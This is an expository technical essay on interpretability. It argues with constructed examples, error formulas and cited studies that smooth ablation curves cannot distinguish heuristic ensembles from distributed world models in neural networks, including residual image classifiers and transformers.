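# Why smooth ablation curves cannot by themselves distinguish heuristic ensembles from distributed world models

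## What an ablation curve measures and what it is asked to decide

An ablation curve plots a trained neural network's performance as a researcher switches off more and more of its parts. Interpretability researchers use such curves to help work out how a network produces its outputs, because training sets the network's weights without explaining what they do. Some infer from a gradual decline that the network consists of many small rules of thumb working side by side, and from a sudden collapse that one central mechanism has broken. The first inference is unsafe, because performance can also decline gradually when the network spreads a single mechanism over many neurons or keeps spare copies of it.

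### Layers that add to a running state

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each word or piece of a word starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The field calls this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write its value after $L$ layers as

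$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector. $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of layer $\ell$'s attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. $\text{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a block of neurons, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The last step turns the final state into a score for every possible next word.

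Although the state is a sum, deleting an early term also changes the later ones, because later layers take the running state as their input.

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can remove on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in activation space. The activity of a layer with 500 neurons, for example, is a point in a 500-dimensional activation space, and each direction in that space is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons.

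### What goes in the hole

Ablation removes a component's contribution, but later layers still need some value in its place. Zero ablation supplies zero, mean ablation supplies the component's average over many inputs, and resample ablation supplies its value on another, randomly chosen input.

The damage measured in an ablation depends heavily on what replaces the component's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because it carries information about a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the network's activity in a way that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. A constant carries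 no information about the input, so any damage beyond that minimum must be spoofing. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences it had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the minimum was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% under mean ablation and 17.7% under resampling. On this account, the replacement caused most of the damage that the standard methods measured.

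The methods don't have a fixed ranking by damage either. Zero ablation did the most damage of the three in that experiment, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found mean ablation more harmful than zero ablation in image classifiers. Qualitative comparisons can still hold across methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons tied to one domain hurt a 32-billion-parameter model more inside that domain than outside it, with each of the three replacements tested. The most harmful replacement was the neuron's value on a matched alternative input, which steers the model towards a wrong answer.

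That last operation has a second use, called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen activation with its value from another input, and observes how the output changes. If the output moves towards the answer for the second input, the activation carries information that the network uses. Unlike random removal, patching can test what a component represents as well as whether the network depends on it.

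### From single removals to a curve

Morcos and colleagues give a clear example of the procedure. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and two larger ones on photographs, and then, in outline, did the following:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Clamp the first to zero, run the network on its training examples, and record the accuracy.
3. Clamp the second as well, leaving the first off, and record again. Go on until every component is off.
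4. Repeat with new random orders (they used ten) and average the accuracies at each count.

The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and must end at chance, so only the path between them is unknown.

The order of removal has to be random because a chosen order can produce nearly any curve. *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (2021) ranks the units of an image classifier by a measure of how structured their responses are, then removes them from either end of the ranking and scores the network on a single class of pictures. Removing units from one end brings accuracy to zero after about 38 units. Removing them from the other end raises accuracy from 0.54 to 1.0 by the time 96% of the units are gone, and accuracy drops to zero only within the last 30. A network that assigned every picture to the tested class would also score 1.0. *Understanding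 Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that the activation function and the regularisation used in training also change the result.

Averaging over random removal orders can itself produce a gentle slope. Suppose that a network of 100 components depends entirely on one of them, scoring 95% with it and 10% without it. In any single run, accuracy stays at 95% until that component is removed, then drops to 10%. The component is equally likely to be removed at any point in the order, so the average accuracy after $k$ removals is $95 - 0.85k$ per cent, a straight line. The individual runs, or the spread between them, would show the sudden drop that the average hides.

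Averaging over inputs can also hide large effects on particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) shows that removing a single unit from an image classifier can greatly lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

A single large language model can produce both shapes of curve. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking a handful of carefully chosen neurons makes a model's language ability collapse, whereas masking hundreds or thousands in other parts of the same blocks raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by no more than a factor of ten. A network therefore has a separate ablation curve for each choice of components, replacement, order and task.

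### Hundreds of rules or one board

The two explanations that people want to tell apart with the curve are easiest to see in a board game. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The moves it predicts are still almost always legal.

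One explanation is a heuristic ensemble, or bag of heuristics, made up of many separate rules, each valid for some inputs and each adding a little to the answer. One rule might be "if the list already contains D6, lower the score of D6". Another might be "if the opponent has just played C4 and D4 was mine, raise the score of B4", which is correct only if the disc on D4 has not changed colour since. Several hundred such rules could together predict well without the network ever representing the whole position.

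The other explanation is a world model, an internal state that represents the situation the task is about and that the network uses to produce its outputs. Here that would be an encoding of all 64 squares, updated after every move, from which the network computes a score for each candidate move.

To look for such a state, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's activations to predict some property, such as whether D4 holds the mover's disc. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it, so the definition of a world model also needs a test by intervention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how two teams ran that test on Othello-GPT. When they altered the encoded board, the model switched to moves that were legal only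 on the altered board.

### Why a gentle slope looks like many parts

The case for reading heuristics off a gentle slope rests on simple arithmetic. Call the score of the correct answer minus the score of a rival the margin, and suppose that $n$ independent rules each contribute an amount $v_i$ to it:

$$m = v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n$$

Removing $k$ of the $n$ rules at random shrinks the margin from $m$ to $(1 - k/n)\,m$ on average. Each removal has little effect, so accuracy declines gradually as the margins of a few more inputs at a time fall below zero. By contrast, if a mechanism is a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, the first removal that hits the chain should ruin the output.

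Inferring an ensemble from a smooth ablation curve is appealing because the additive form of the residual stream seems to suit that interpretation, and because researchers can run the test without knowing what the network represents. The best-known argument of this kind supports the claim that residual image classifiers behave like ensembles of shallower networks.

The inference from a single mechanism to an abrupt fall in performance assumes that the mechanism sits in one place. Ablation curves have also supported nearly the opposite reading. Morcos and colleagues compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks forced to memorise randomly assigned labels. They argued that a memorising network uses more of its capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something it needs. The networks that had learned real patterns did decline more gradually, even though memorised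 random labels are about as close as a network gets to a collection of unrelated facts.

### How one model can fade

Superposition is the first reason to doubt that a single mechanism must break abruptly. A layer with $N$ neurons has only $N$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more than $N$ features if their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this interference is tolerable when few features are active at a time, and that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with layer size. Superposition implies a distributed representation, in which many neurons jointly encode a quantity that none of them carries alone. If Othello-GPT stored its board this way, deleting one neuron would slightly weaken the record of many squares and destroy none. Barez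 and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to several unrelated things without it.

Redundancy has a similar effect. If several components carry the same information, removing one may not affect performance, and the point of failure depends on when the last copy is removed. Averaging over random removal orders spreads these failures along the curve.

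Training can directly encourage copying. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, so the network learns to produce correct outputs with parts missing. Morcos and colleagues reason that a network with enough capacity can do this by duplicating information in several directions. Dropout does not encourage more duplicates than the dropout rate requires.

### Identifiability

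Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the available data fit only one of its candidate values. If a basket of apples and pears is on a scale, each reading equals the weight of the apples $a$ plus the weight of the pears $b$, plus some measurement error. Two kilograms of apples with three of pears produce the same distribution of readings as one kilogram with four. A million readings would determine the total to the gram, but not how much of it is apples. Weighing the apples separately would determine the split.

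Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of evidence. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour without error, and more than one algorithm matched its internal states perfectly under intervention.

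*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a toy example in which two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If either node is set to zero, the other still gives the right output, so three explanations ("$A$", "$B$" and "both") pass the standard test without error. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, since $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. A different intervention does help. Forcing $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only $B$ matters, and doing the same to $B$ rules out $A$ alone. The right intervention is obvious in this example, but finding it is an open problem in a large network, where the backup may operate on only some inputs.

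Averaging an ablation curve over more random ablation orders and test inputs narrows its error bars, but cannot distinguish between mechanisms that predict the same curve. One can build networks by hand that have different mechanisms but the same curve.

### Storage and computation

Part of the confusion comes from treating "distributed" and "heuristic" as alternatives, when the first describes how a network stores information and the second describes how it computes with it. A network would have a world model whether it kept its Othello board in 64 groups of neurons, one per square, or spread it across a whole layer. Likewise, the rule about C4 and B4 could occupy one neuron or a direction across five hundred. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats concepts spread over overlapping sets of neurons as the typical situation in interpretability, whatever algorithm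 the network runs on them.

A single network can also use both kinds of computation. Beckmann and Queloz report that Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its encoded board in the last moves of a game. The researchers who noticed this suspected that, once few squares remain, finding a legal move takes less computation with simple heuristics.

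## Three constructed networks with the same ablation curve

A network with $n$ removable components has $2^n$ ablated versions, because each component is either on or off. Twelve components give 4,096 versions, few enough to measure them all, as Yavuz (2026) did for small groups of neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The random-order ablation curve of the same twelve components has 13 points, one for each number removed from 0 to 12, and its middle point averages 924 versions. With 1,000 components, the curve has 1,001 points for about $10^{301}$ versions.

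Versions of a network with the same number of components removed can behave very differently. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied six neurons that make the language model Llama-3.1-8B favour words starting with a vowel after the article "an". They tried all 64 on-off combinations, with almost every other neuron in the same six layers switched off. They measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions match the intact model's and grows as they differ more. With the best pair on and the other four neurons off, the divergence was 0.07, about the same as with all six on. With only three neurons off, including that pair, it was 2.20. In another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, switching off one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

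### What survives the averaging

Any table of $2^n$ performance values can be rewritten as a sum of effects. Each component has an effect of its own, each pair has an extra effect that appears only when both members are on, and so on up to a single term for all $n$ together. If $m$ components remain, chosen at random, a given group of $t$ components is still complete with probability $\binom{m}{t}/\binom{n}{t}$. The average performance with $m$ components left is therefore

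$$A(m) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} W_t \,\frac{\binom{m}{t}}{\binom{n}{t}}$$

where $W_t$ is the total of all the effects that belong to groups of size $t$. The curve determines the $n+1$ totals $W_0, \dots, W_n$, and leaves open how each total divides among the groups.

The simplest case is a margin that is a sum of contributions, with no interactions between components. Each component is present in a fraction $1 - k/n$ of the versions with $k$ of the $n$ components missing, so the average margin shrinks by that factor, just as it does for independent rules. This holds for any contributions, whether they are all equal, all come from one component, or include large positive and negative values that nearly cancel. The same algebra applies to accuracy when it is additive, so the earlier network with one essential component out of 100 has the same straight averaged curve as a network in which every component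 contributes 0.85 of a percentage point.

A straight ablation curve doesn't prove that a network is additive either. If half of its pairs reinforce each other and the other half interfere with each other by the same amount, the interactions cancel in the average and $W_2$ is zero, even if each interaction is strong.

### Three ways to answer one question

When a network adds up the outputs of its units, its accuracy depends on the spread of the total as well as its average, so quite different mechanisms can produce the same ablation curve. Suppose three networks of 1,000 units each have to answer the same yes/no question, such as whether a particular Othello move is legal. The correct answer $y$ is $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Zero ablation removes all but $m$ of the units, and each network outputs the sign of the total from its remaining units.

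The voting network is a pure heuristic ensemble. Each unit is a separate rule of thumb that uses its own part of the input to output $+1$ or $-1$. Each rule is right 57.8% of the time, and the rules' errors are independent.

In the superposition network, an earlier stage computes the whole position and a layer stores it. That layer holds, say, 5,000 features in its 1,000 units. Each feature has its own pattern, which assigns a random sign to every unit. A unit's activity is the sum of the active features' values, each multiplied by that feature's sign at that unit. One feature is the answer $y$. On any input, 40 other features of equal strength are also active, each with a random value of $+1$ or $-1$, and the set of 40 changes from input to input. The next layer reads the answer by multiplying each unit's activity by the answer's sign at that unit and adding up the results.

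The copy network also computes the answer once, in an earlier stage, and then stores 1,000 copies of it. Each copy equals $y$ plus independent noise with variance 40, so the noise is typically about six times as large as the answer.

### One error formula

Suppose the correct answer is yes; the other case is symmetric. A network errs when its total falls below zero, so its error rate depends on $z$, the number of standard deviations between the average total and zero. If the total is normally distributed, the error rate is $Q(z)$, the probability that a normal variable lands more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

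For the voting network, let $p$ be the chance that a rule is right. One vote has mean $2p-1$ and variance $4p(1-p)$, so $m$ independent votes have mean $m(2p-1)$ and variance $4mp(1-p)$. Hence

$$z = \sqrt{m}\;\frac{p - \tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

At $p = 0.578$ the fraction equals $1/\sqrt{40}$, so $z = \sqrt{m/40}$. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 works because $z$ grows with $m$. *Jury theorems* gives the two premises that such results often rest on, that voters err independently and that each is competent.

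For the superposition network, let $s_i$ be the answer's sign at unit $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be the sign there of interfering feature $j$, and let $f_j$ be that feature's value. Dividing the reading by $n = 1{,}000$ gives

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\Big(s_i y + \sum_{j=1}^{40} s_{ij} f_j\Big) = \frac{m}{n}\,y + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{40} s_i s_{ij} f_j$$

The first term is the signal, of size $m/n$. The double sum has $40m$ entries, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the interference has mean zero and variance $40m/n^2$. The ratio of signal to standard deviation is

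$$z = \frac{m/n}{\sqrt{40m}/n} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{40}}$$

For the copy network, $m$ copies add up to a mean of $m$ with a variance of $40m$, and $z$ is once more $\sqrt{m/40}$. All three networks therefore err with probability

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{40}}\right)$$

| Units left | Units removed | $\sqrt{m/40}$ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.00 | about 3 in 10 million |
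| 750 | 250 | 4.33 | about 7 in a million |
| 500 | 500 | 3.54 | 0.02% |
| 250 | 750 | 2.50 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 900 | 1.58 | 5.7% |
| 50 | 950 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 10 | 990 | 0.50 | 31% |

Accuracy falls without any sudden drop. Removing half the units adds about one error per 5,000 answers, and with 90% removed the networks are still right 94% of the time. Only one of the three networks consists of many independent rules, so inferring that structure from the curve would be wrong for the other two.

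The normal approximation changes the error rates only slightly. Summing the exact binomial probabilities for the voting network, with ties settled by a coin toss, gives an error rate of 31.4% with ten rules and 3.4 in 10 million with a thousand. The approximation gives 30.9% and 2.9 in 10 million.

The three curves coincide because they depend only on the mean and variance of a unit's vote. In all three networks, dividing a vote by its mean of 0.156 gives the right answer plus an error with a variance of 40. A single unit is right only 56% to 58% of the time, whether it is a rule, a thousandth of a stored position or a noisy copy.

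More removal data would not help. Within each network the units are interchangeable, so the error rate depends only on how many are left, and even the full table of $2^{1000}$ values would look essentially the same for all three. Changing the replacement value doesn't help either. Every unit averages zero over a balanced set of questions, which makes mean ablation identical to zero ablation. Under resample ablation, with a separate random input for each missing unit, the replacements add noise with a variance of 41 apiece, and

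$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{40m + 41(n-m)}}$$

for all three networks. At 500 units the error rate rises from 0.02% to 0.65%, again in all of them. To tell the networks apart one has to change what the units carry, for instance by reversing the answer at the earlier stage, rather than how many there are.

### The arithmetic of interference

The superposition network follows a scheme from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress many features through a narrow layer and then recover them. The networks used superposition when most features were inactive on any one input. For each feature, Elhage and colleagues add up the squared overlaps between its direction and those of all the other features. If the total is 1 or more, some combination of other features can excite its direction as strongly as the feature itself does.

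In the superposition network, two random sign patterns over $m$ units have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The 40 active features therefore contribute $40/m$ in total, which is 0.04 for the intact layer. This total reaches 1 when 40 units are left, where the error rate is 16%. Ablation shortens the patterns in this network, which makes them harder to tell apart, but it does not delete the answer.

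Sparsity keeps the total small in the intact network. If all 5,000 features stored in the layer were active at once, the intact network would get a third of its inputs wrong.

The formula predates the interpretability work. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) analysed memories that store a sequence by adding random vectors together. For $M$ patterns of $+1$ and $-1$ over $N$ neurons, the signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{N/(M-1)}$, or close to $\sqrt{N/M}$ when $M$ is large. With 1,000 neurons and 41 patterns, the ratio is 5, the value in the table's first row. Their simulations matched the theory across a range of sizes.

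Two of their further results show that more networks have this curve. Setting a random share of the pattern entries to zero leaves the ratio unchanged until almost all of them are zero, so the features need not involve every unit. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the read-out changes the ratio to $\sqrt{N/(M+\sigma^2)}$, so one unit of noise variance lowers the ratio as much as one more stored pattern. A layer with 20 interfering features and noise of variance 20 would have the same ablation curve as a layer with 40 features and no noise, or as 1,000 noisy copies with no interference.

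Random signs are close to the best available arrangement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on overlap. For $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least $d(d-m)/m$. With 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot fall below 0.0008, and random signs give 0.001. Frady and colleagues tried to improve on random vectors by training the stored patterns and the read-out, but got no better recall than the theory predicts for random ones.

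### Interference inside a trained transformer

Constructed networks show what is possible, but trained networks may not contain anything similar. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between input tokens, positions, internal features and output tokens. All of these share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so some connections exist only because their endpoints overlap there.

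Their example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to complete with "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to the output "utions". That sequence never occurs in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. The model still gets "E" right because it adds the scores from three paths. Each path gives its highest score to a different wrong continuation, but "E" is the only candidate that all three score fairly high, so it has the highest total. Adding scores in this way also keeps the superposition network accurate.

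Turner and colleagues then removed connections in order of their effect on the output, starting with the least effective. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, was about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 70% of the connections raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. These results don't test the formula, because the connections were removed in a chosen order, whereas the formula concerns units ablated at random. They do show that a trained network with demonstrable interference can degrade gently as most of its connections are removed.

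Random signs spread interference evenly across connections, but training confined it to the weaker ones. Almost all of the trained model's most effective connections were helpful, and the strongest of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) links the mistakes of larger language models to overlap among the features that are active together.

### When the assumptions fail

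Independent errors are the assumption most likely to fail. Rules trained on the same data tend to go wrong on the same inputs. If any two votes have a correlation of $\gamma$ in their errors, then according to *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how groups of solvers combine, $m$ voters concentrate their vote share only as sharply as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, and never better than $1/\gamma$. A correlation as small as 0.01 reduces 1,000 rules to the equivalent of 91. If the total stays roughly normal, the intact network then errs 6.6% of the time, and with 900 rules gone it errs 13% of the time. Correlated errors make a network worse and its ablation curve flatter.

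Real correlations can be far higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine language models grading the same items are equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 under the formula above. Those are separate models, not parts of one network, but the parts of a single network have even more training in common.

It might seem that correlation would at least separate the three networks, since "shared errors" sounds like a property of rules. It does not. If the copies share part of their noise, because the earlier stage was itself unsure of the answer, the total's variance grows by the same factor $1 + (m-1)\gamma$. In the superposition network the counterpart is a systematic overlap $\rho$ between the answer's pattern and each interfering pattern, and the factor is $1 + (m-1)\rho^2$. An overlap of 0.1, which means that two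 patterns agree on 55% of the units instead of 50%, does exactly what a correlation of 0.01 does in the other networks. All three then follow

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{40\,(1+(m-1)\gamma)}}\right)$$

So a curve flatter than the one in the table is still no evidence for one mechanism over the others, because any of them can fit the data with one more unknown, $\gamma$.

Trained features need not have random patterns or independent values. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in passages of text. Words that tend to appear together ended up with overlapping patterns, especially when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights. "December" then adds to the reading of "Christmas", which helps because the two usually do occur together.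 Part of the interference for such a feature therefore acts as signal, and the error rate falls below the rate the formula gives. On an unusual input that contains "December" but not "Christmas", the same overlap makes a mistake more likely.

The formula's read-out is also a plain sum, while real networks apply nonlinear functions that can remove small errors before they accumulate. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) finds signs that language models respond differently to disturbances along feature directions than along others, as a mechanism for cleaning up interference would require. A network with such a mechanism should stay near its full accuracy for longer than the table suggests, then fall more steeply once the interference grows too large to filter. Its accuracy would drop sharply even though it stores a single model, so a sharp drop is no more reliable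 than a gradual one for identifying the underlying mechanism.

The result depends most on removing units at random. On a typical input to the intact voting network, 578 rules vote for the correct answer and 422 against it, a lead of 156. Removing 157 of the correct voters, 16% of the units, reverses the decision, whereas removing 500 units at random reverses about one decision in 5,000. Targeted removal is also effective on the other two networks, because in each of them a large minority of units pushes toward the wrong answer on any given input.

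## Residual image classifiers as ensembles or as stepwise refinement

Residual networks were the first image classifiers that were practical to train with more than a hundred layers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) argued that they behave like ensembles, based on experiments that deleted and reordered parts of trained networks and measured how fast the error rose. The same year, a second group explained the same results without treating the networks as ensembles.

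A residual network is a stack of blocks that, like a transformer's layers, each add their output to a running state. If block $i$ computes the function $f_i$, the state after it is

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

A few downsampling blocks also shrink the grid of image positions and change how many values the network keeps at each position. The blocks between two such changes form a stage.

### Counting paths

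Veit and colleagues proposed an "unraveled view" of this stack. For three blocks, substituting each equation into the next gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

The signal can pass through $f_i$ or skip it at every block, so three blocks give $2^3 = 8$ paths from input to output, and $n$ blocks give $2^n$. Deleting a block removes the half of the paths that run through it. A plain network has no skip connections, so deleting any layer breaks its only path.

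The network has fewer separate parts than paths. The formula above has four terms, although there are eight paths, because $f_3$ is nonlinear and its output doesn't split into one piece per path. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive an expansion that does split into separate models. They multiply each block's output by a factor $\lambda$ and write the network as a series in $\lambda$. The series starts with a simple base model, adds $n$ models that each use one block, then $n(n-1)/2$ models that each use a pair, and so on. They note that the comparison with an ordinary ensemble "is not exact" because the paths share parameters.

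Their expansion holds for any weights, including random ones. A residual network therefore has the form of an ensemble before training starts, and only experiments can show whether the trained network works like one.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a plain 15-layer VGG-style network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer reduced it to chance (90% error). They then deleted each of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer residual network in turn, without retraining. Deleting a downsampling block had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. A 200-layer residual network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset behaved similarly.

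Next they deleted random sets of blocks, reasoning that an ensemble's performance depends smoothly on the number of its members. Error rose smoothly from about 6% for the intact network to around 20% with ten blocks deleted. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper mistakenly says one in a million). With twenty blocks deleted, performance dropped severely. In a third experiment they swapped random pairs of blocks with matching dimensions, and error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

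Veit et al. (2016) concluded from the smooth deletion curve that "residual networks behave like ensembles", though they added that the networks are not "strict ensembles". This inference is valid only if no other mechanism produces a smooth curve, and the constructed networks in the previous section show that other mechanisms do.

The path count also doesn't fully fit their own data. Deleting any one block removes exactly half of the paths, so if only the path count mattered, every deletion would do equal damage. But deleting a downsampling block did more damage than deleting other blocks.

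Veit and colleagues refined the picture by asking which paths matter in training. Nearly all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

With ten of 54 blocks removed, 34% of the five-block paths and 1.5% of the 17-block paths remain. A new network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which kept the paths short, had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training. Long paths are evidently unnecessary for training, but this result doesn't show whether the short ones act as separate members of an ensemble or as shorter runs of one procedure.

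### One estimate, improved in place

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argue in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that a block can still work when deletions and swaps change its input because all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. In their account, the first block produces a rough estimate, the later ones improve it, and a new level of representation begins only at the next stage. They reproduce a visualisation in which the nine image patches that most excite one unit after the first block are three light sources and six shiny highlights. Two blocks later, eight of the nine are highlights, so the unit still detects the same kind of thing, but more selectively.

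On the stepwise refinement account, deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the features it normally receives. In the plain VGG network, every layer computes a new representation, so deleting one gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training. Swapping two blocks within a stage does little harm because both take in and put out the same features. Downsampling blocks should matter more because they change the representation.

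A simple model shows how well refinement fits the deletion curves. Suppose that each block closes a tenth of the gap between the current estimate $h$ and the final value $A$:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + 0.1\,(A - h_i)$$

If each block removes 10% of the remaining gap, $0.9^m$ of the original gap remains after $m$ blocks. That is 0.3% for all 54 blocks, 1.0% with ten deleted, 2.8% with twenty deleted and 23% with forty deleted. This model refines a single estimate and has no independent members, but it degrades smoothly and is unaffected by the order of the blocks, as is a sum of independent votes. The lesion experiments therefore don't distinguish the two accounts, although the extra damage from deleting downsampling blocks slightly favors refinement.

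### What the zero-mean test can decide

Greff and colleagues also derived a prediction from their account. Let $a_i^k$ be the activity of unit $i$ after block $k$ of a stage, and let $A_i$ be the value that it converges to. An early estimate may be far off on any one image, but it should not be systematically too high or too low. Averaged over images $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0$$

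If the blocks refine the estimate, the spread of this error should also shrink from one block to the next.

To test this, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet images through a trained 50-layer residual network and computed the mean and standard deviation of the error after each block. In each of the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero and the standard deviation shrank along the stage. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were systematically too low, which they took as a sign of a weakness in the architecture.

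These results support refinement less than they seem to. If the error averages zero after every block, each block's update must also average zero. The network uses batch normalisation inside its blocks, which rescales activity around a common average, and Greff and colleagues say this makes a zero-mean update a reasonable assumption. They also trained a version without batch normalisation to compare accuracy, and that network would have been a harder test of refinement.

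The spread normally shrinks whatever the blocks compute. $A_i$ is not directly observable, and if the stage's last output stands in for it, the error after block $k$ is minus the sum of the remaining updates, which are fewer after each block. The voting network from the previous section would pass both parts of the test, because each of its votes averages zero over a balanced set of questions and the running total gets closer to the final total with every vote.

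In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) attributed the success of residual networks partly to ensembling and partly to iterative refinement, and looked for more specific evidence of refinement. To a first approximation, a block's update lowers the loss if it points against the gradient of the loss with respect to the current state. They measured the angle between the two in four architectures and found that, on average, the updates of every block pointed against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks. But a useful ensemble member would also lower the loss, so this result fits both accounts. Jastrzębski and colleagues compare it to gradient boosting, an ensemble method that trains each new member to correct the errors of the previous ones.

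Two of their other experiments bear more directly on whether these networks act as ensembles or refine an estimate step by step. In two of the four architectures, the first few blocks changed the state a great deal (the first by up to twice the size of its input), and deleting them severely damaged performance. Most later blocks made small changes, and deleting any one of them did little harm. This suggests that the early blocks build a representation and the later ones adjust it. If the last block refines an estimate, running it for extra rounds should help, so they also ran the last block of a trained 110-layer network for 20 extra steps, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on borderline images rose from 43% to 53%, but the test set had only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images. The loss on the whole test set went up.

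### Deleting and swapping layers in transformers

The transformer version of the experiment gave a similar curve but was interpreted in the opposite way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer of a transformer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer worsened its predictions almost imperceptibly. The paper cites Veit and colleagues' experiments as strong support for Greff and colleagues' view that neighbouring layers encode similar representations.

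Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied both interpretations to the same network. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. These changes generally left 72% to 95% of the models' top predictions unchanged, but deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the output, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia models. They propose that transformers refine features in the first half of the network, and that after the midpoint many neurons form an ensemble to jointly predict the next word. As evidence for the ensemble, they trained probes to predict whether the next word ends in "-ing", and probes that used groups of neurons did better than any single-neuron probe. A single quantity distributed over many noisy neurons would give the same result, because reading more of them averages out the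 noise. Lad and colleagues also suspect that GPT-2 tolerates deletions better than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout.

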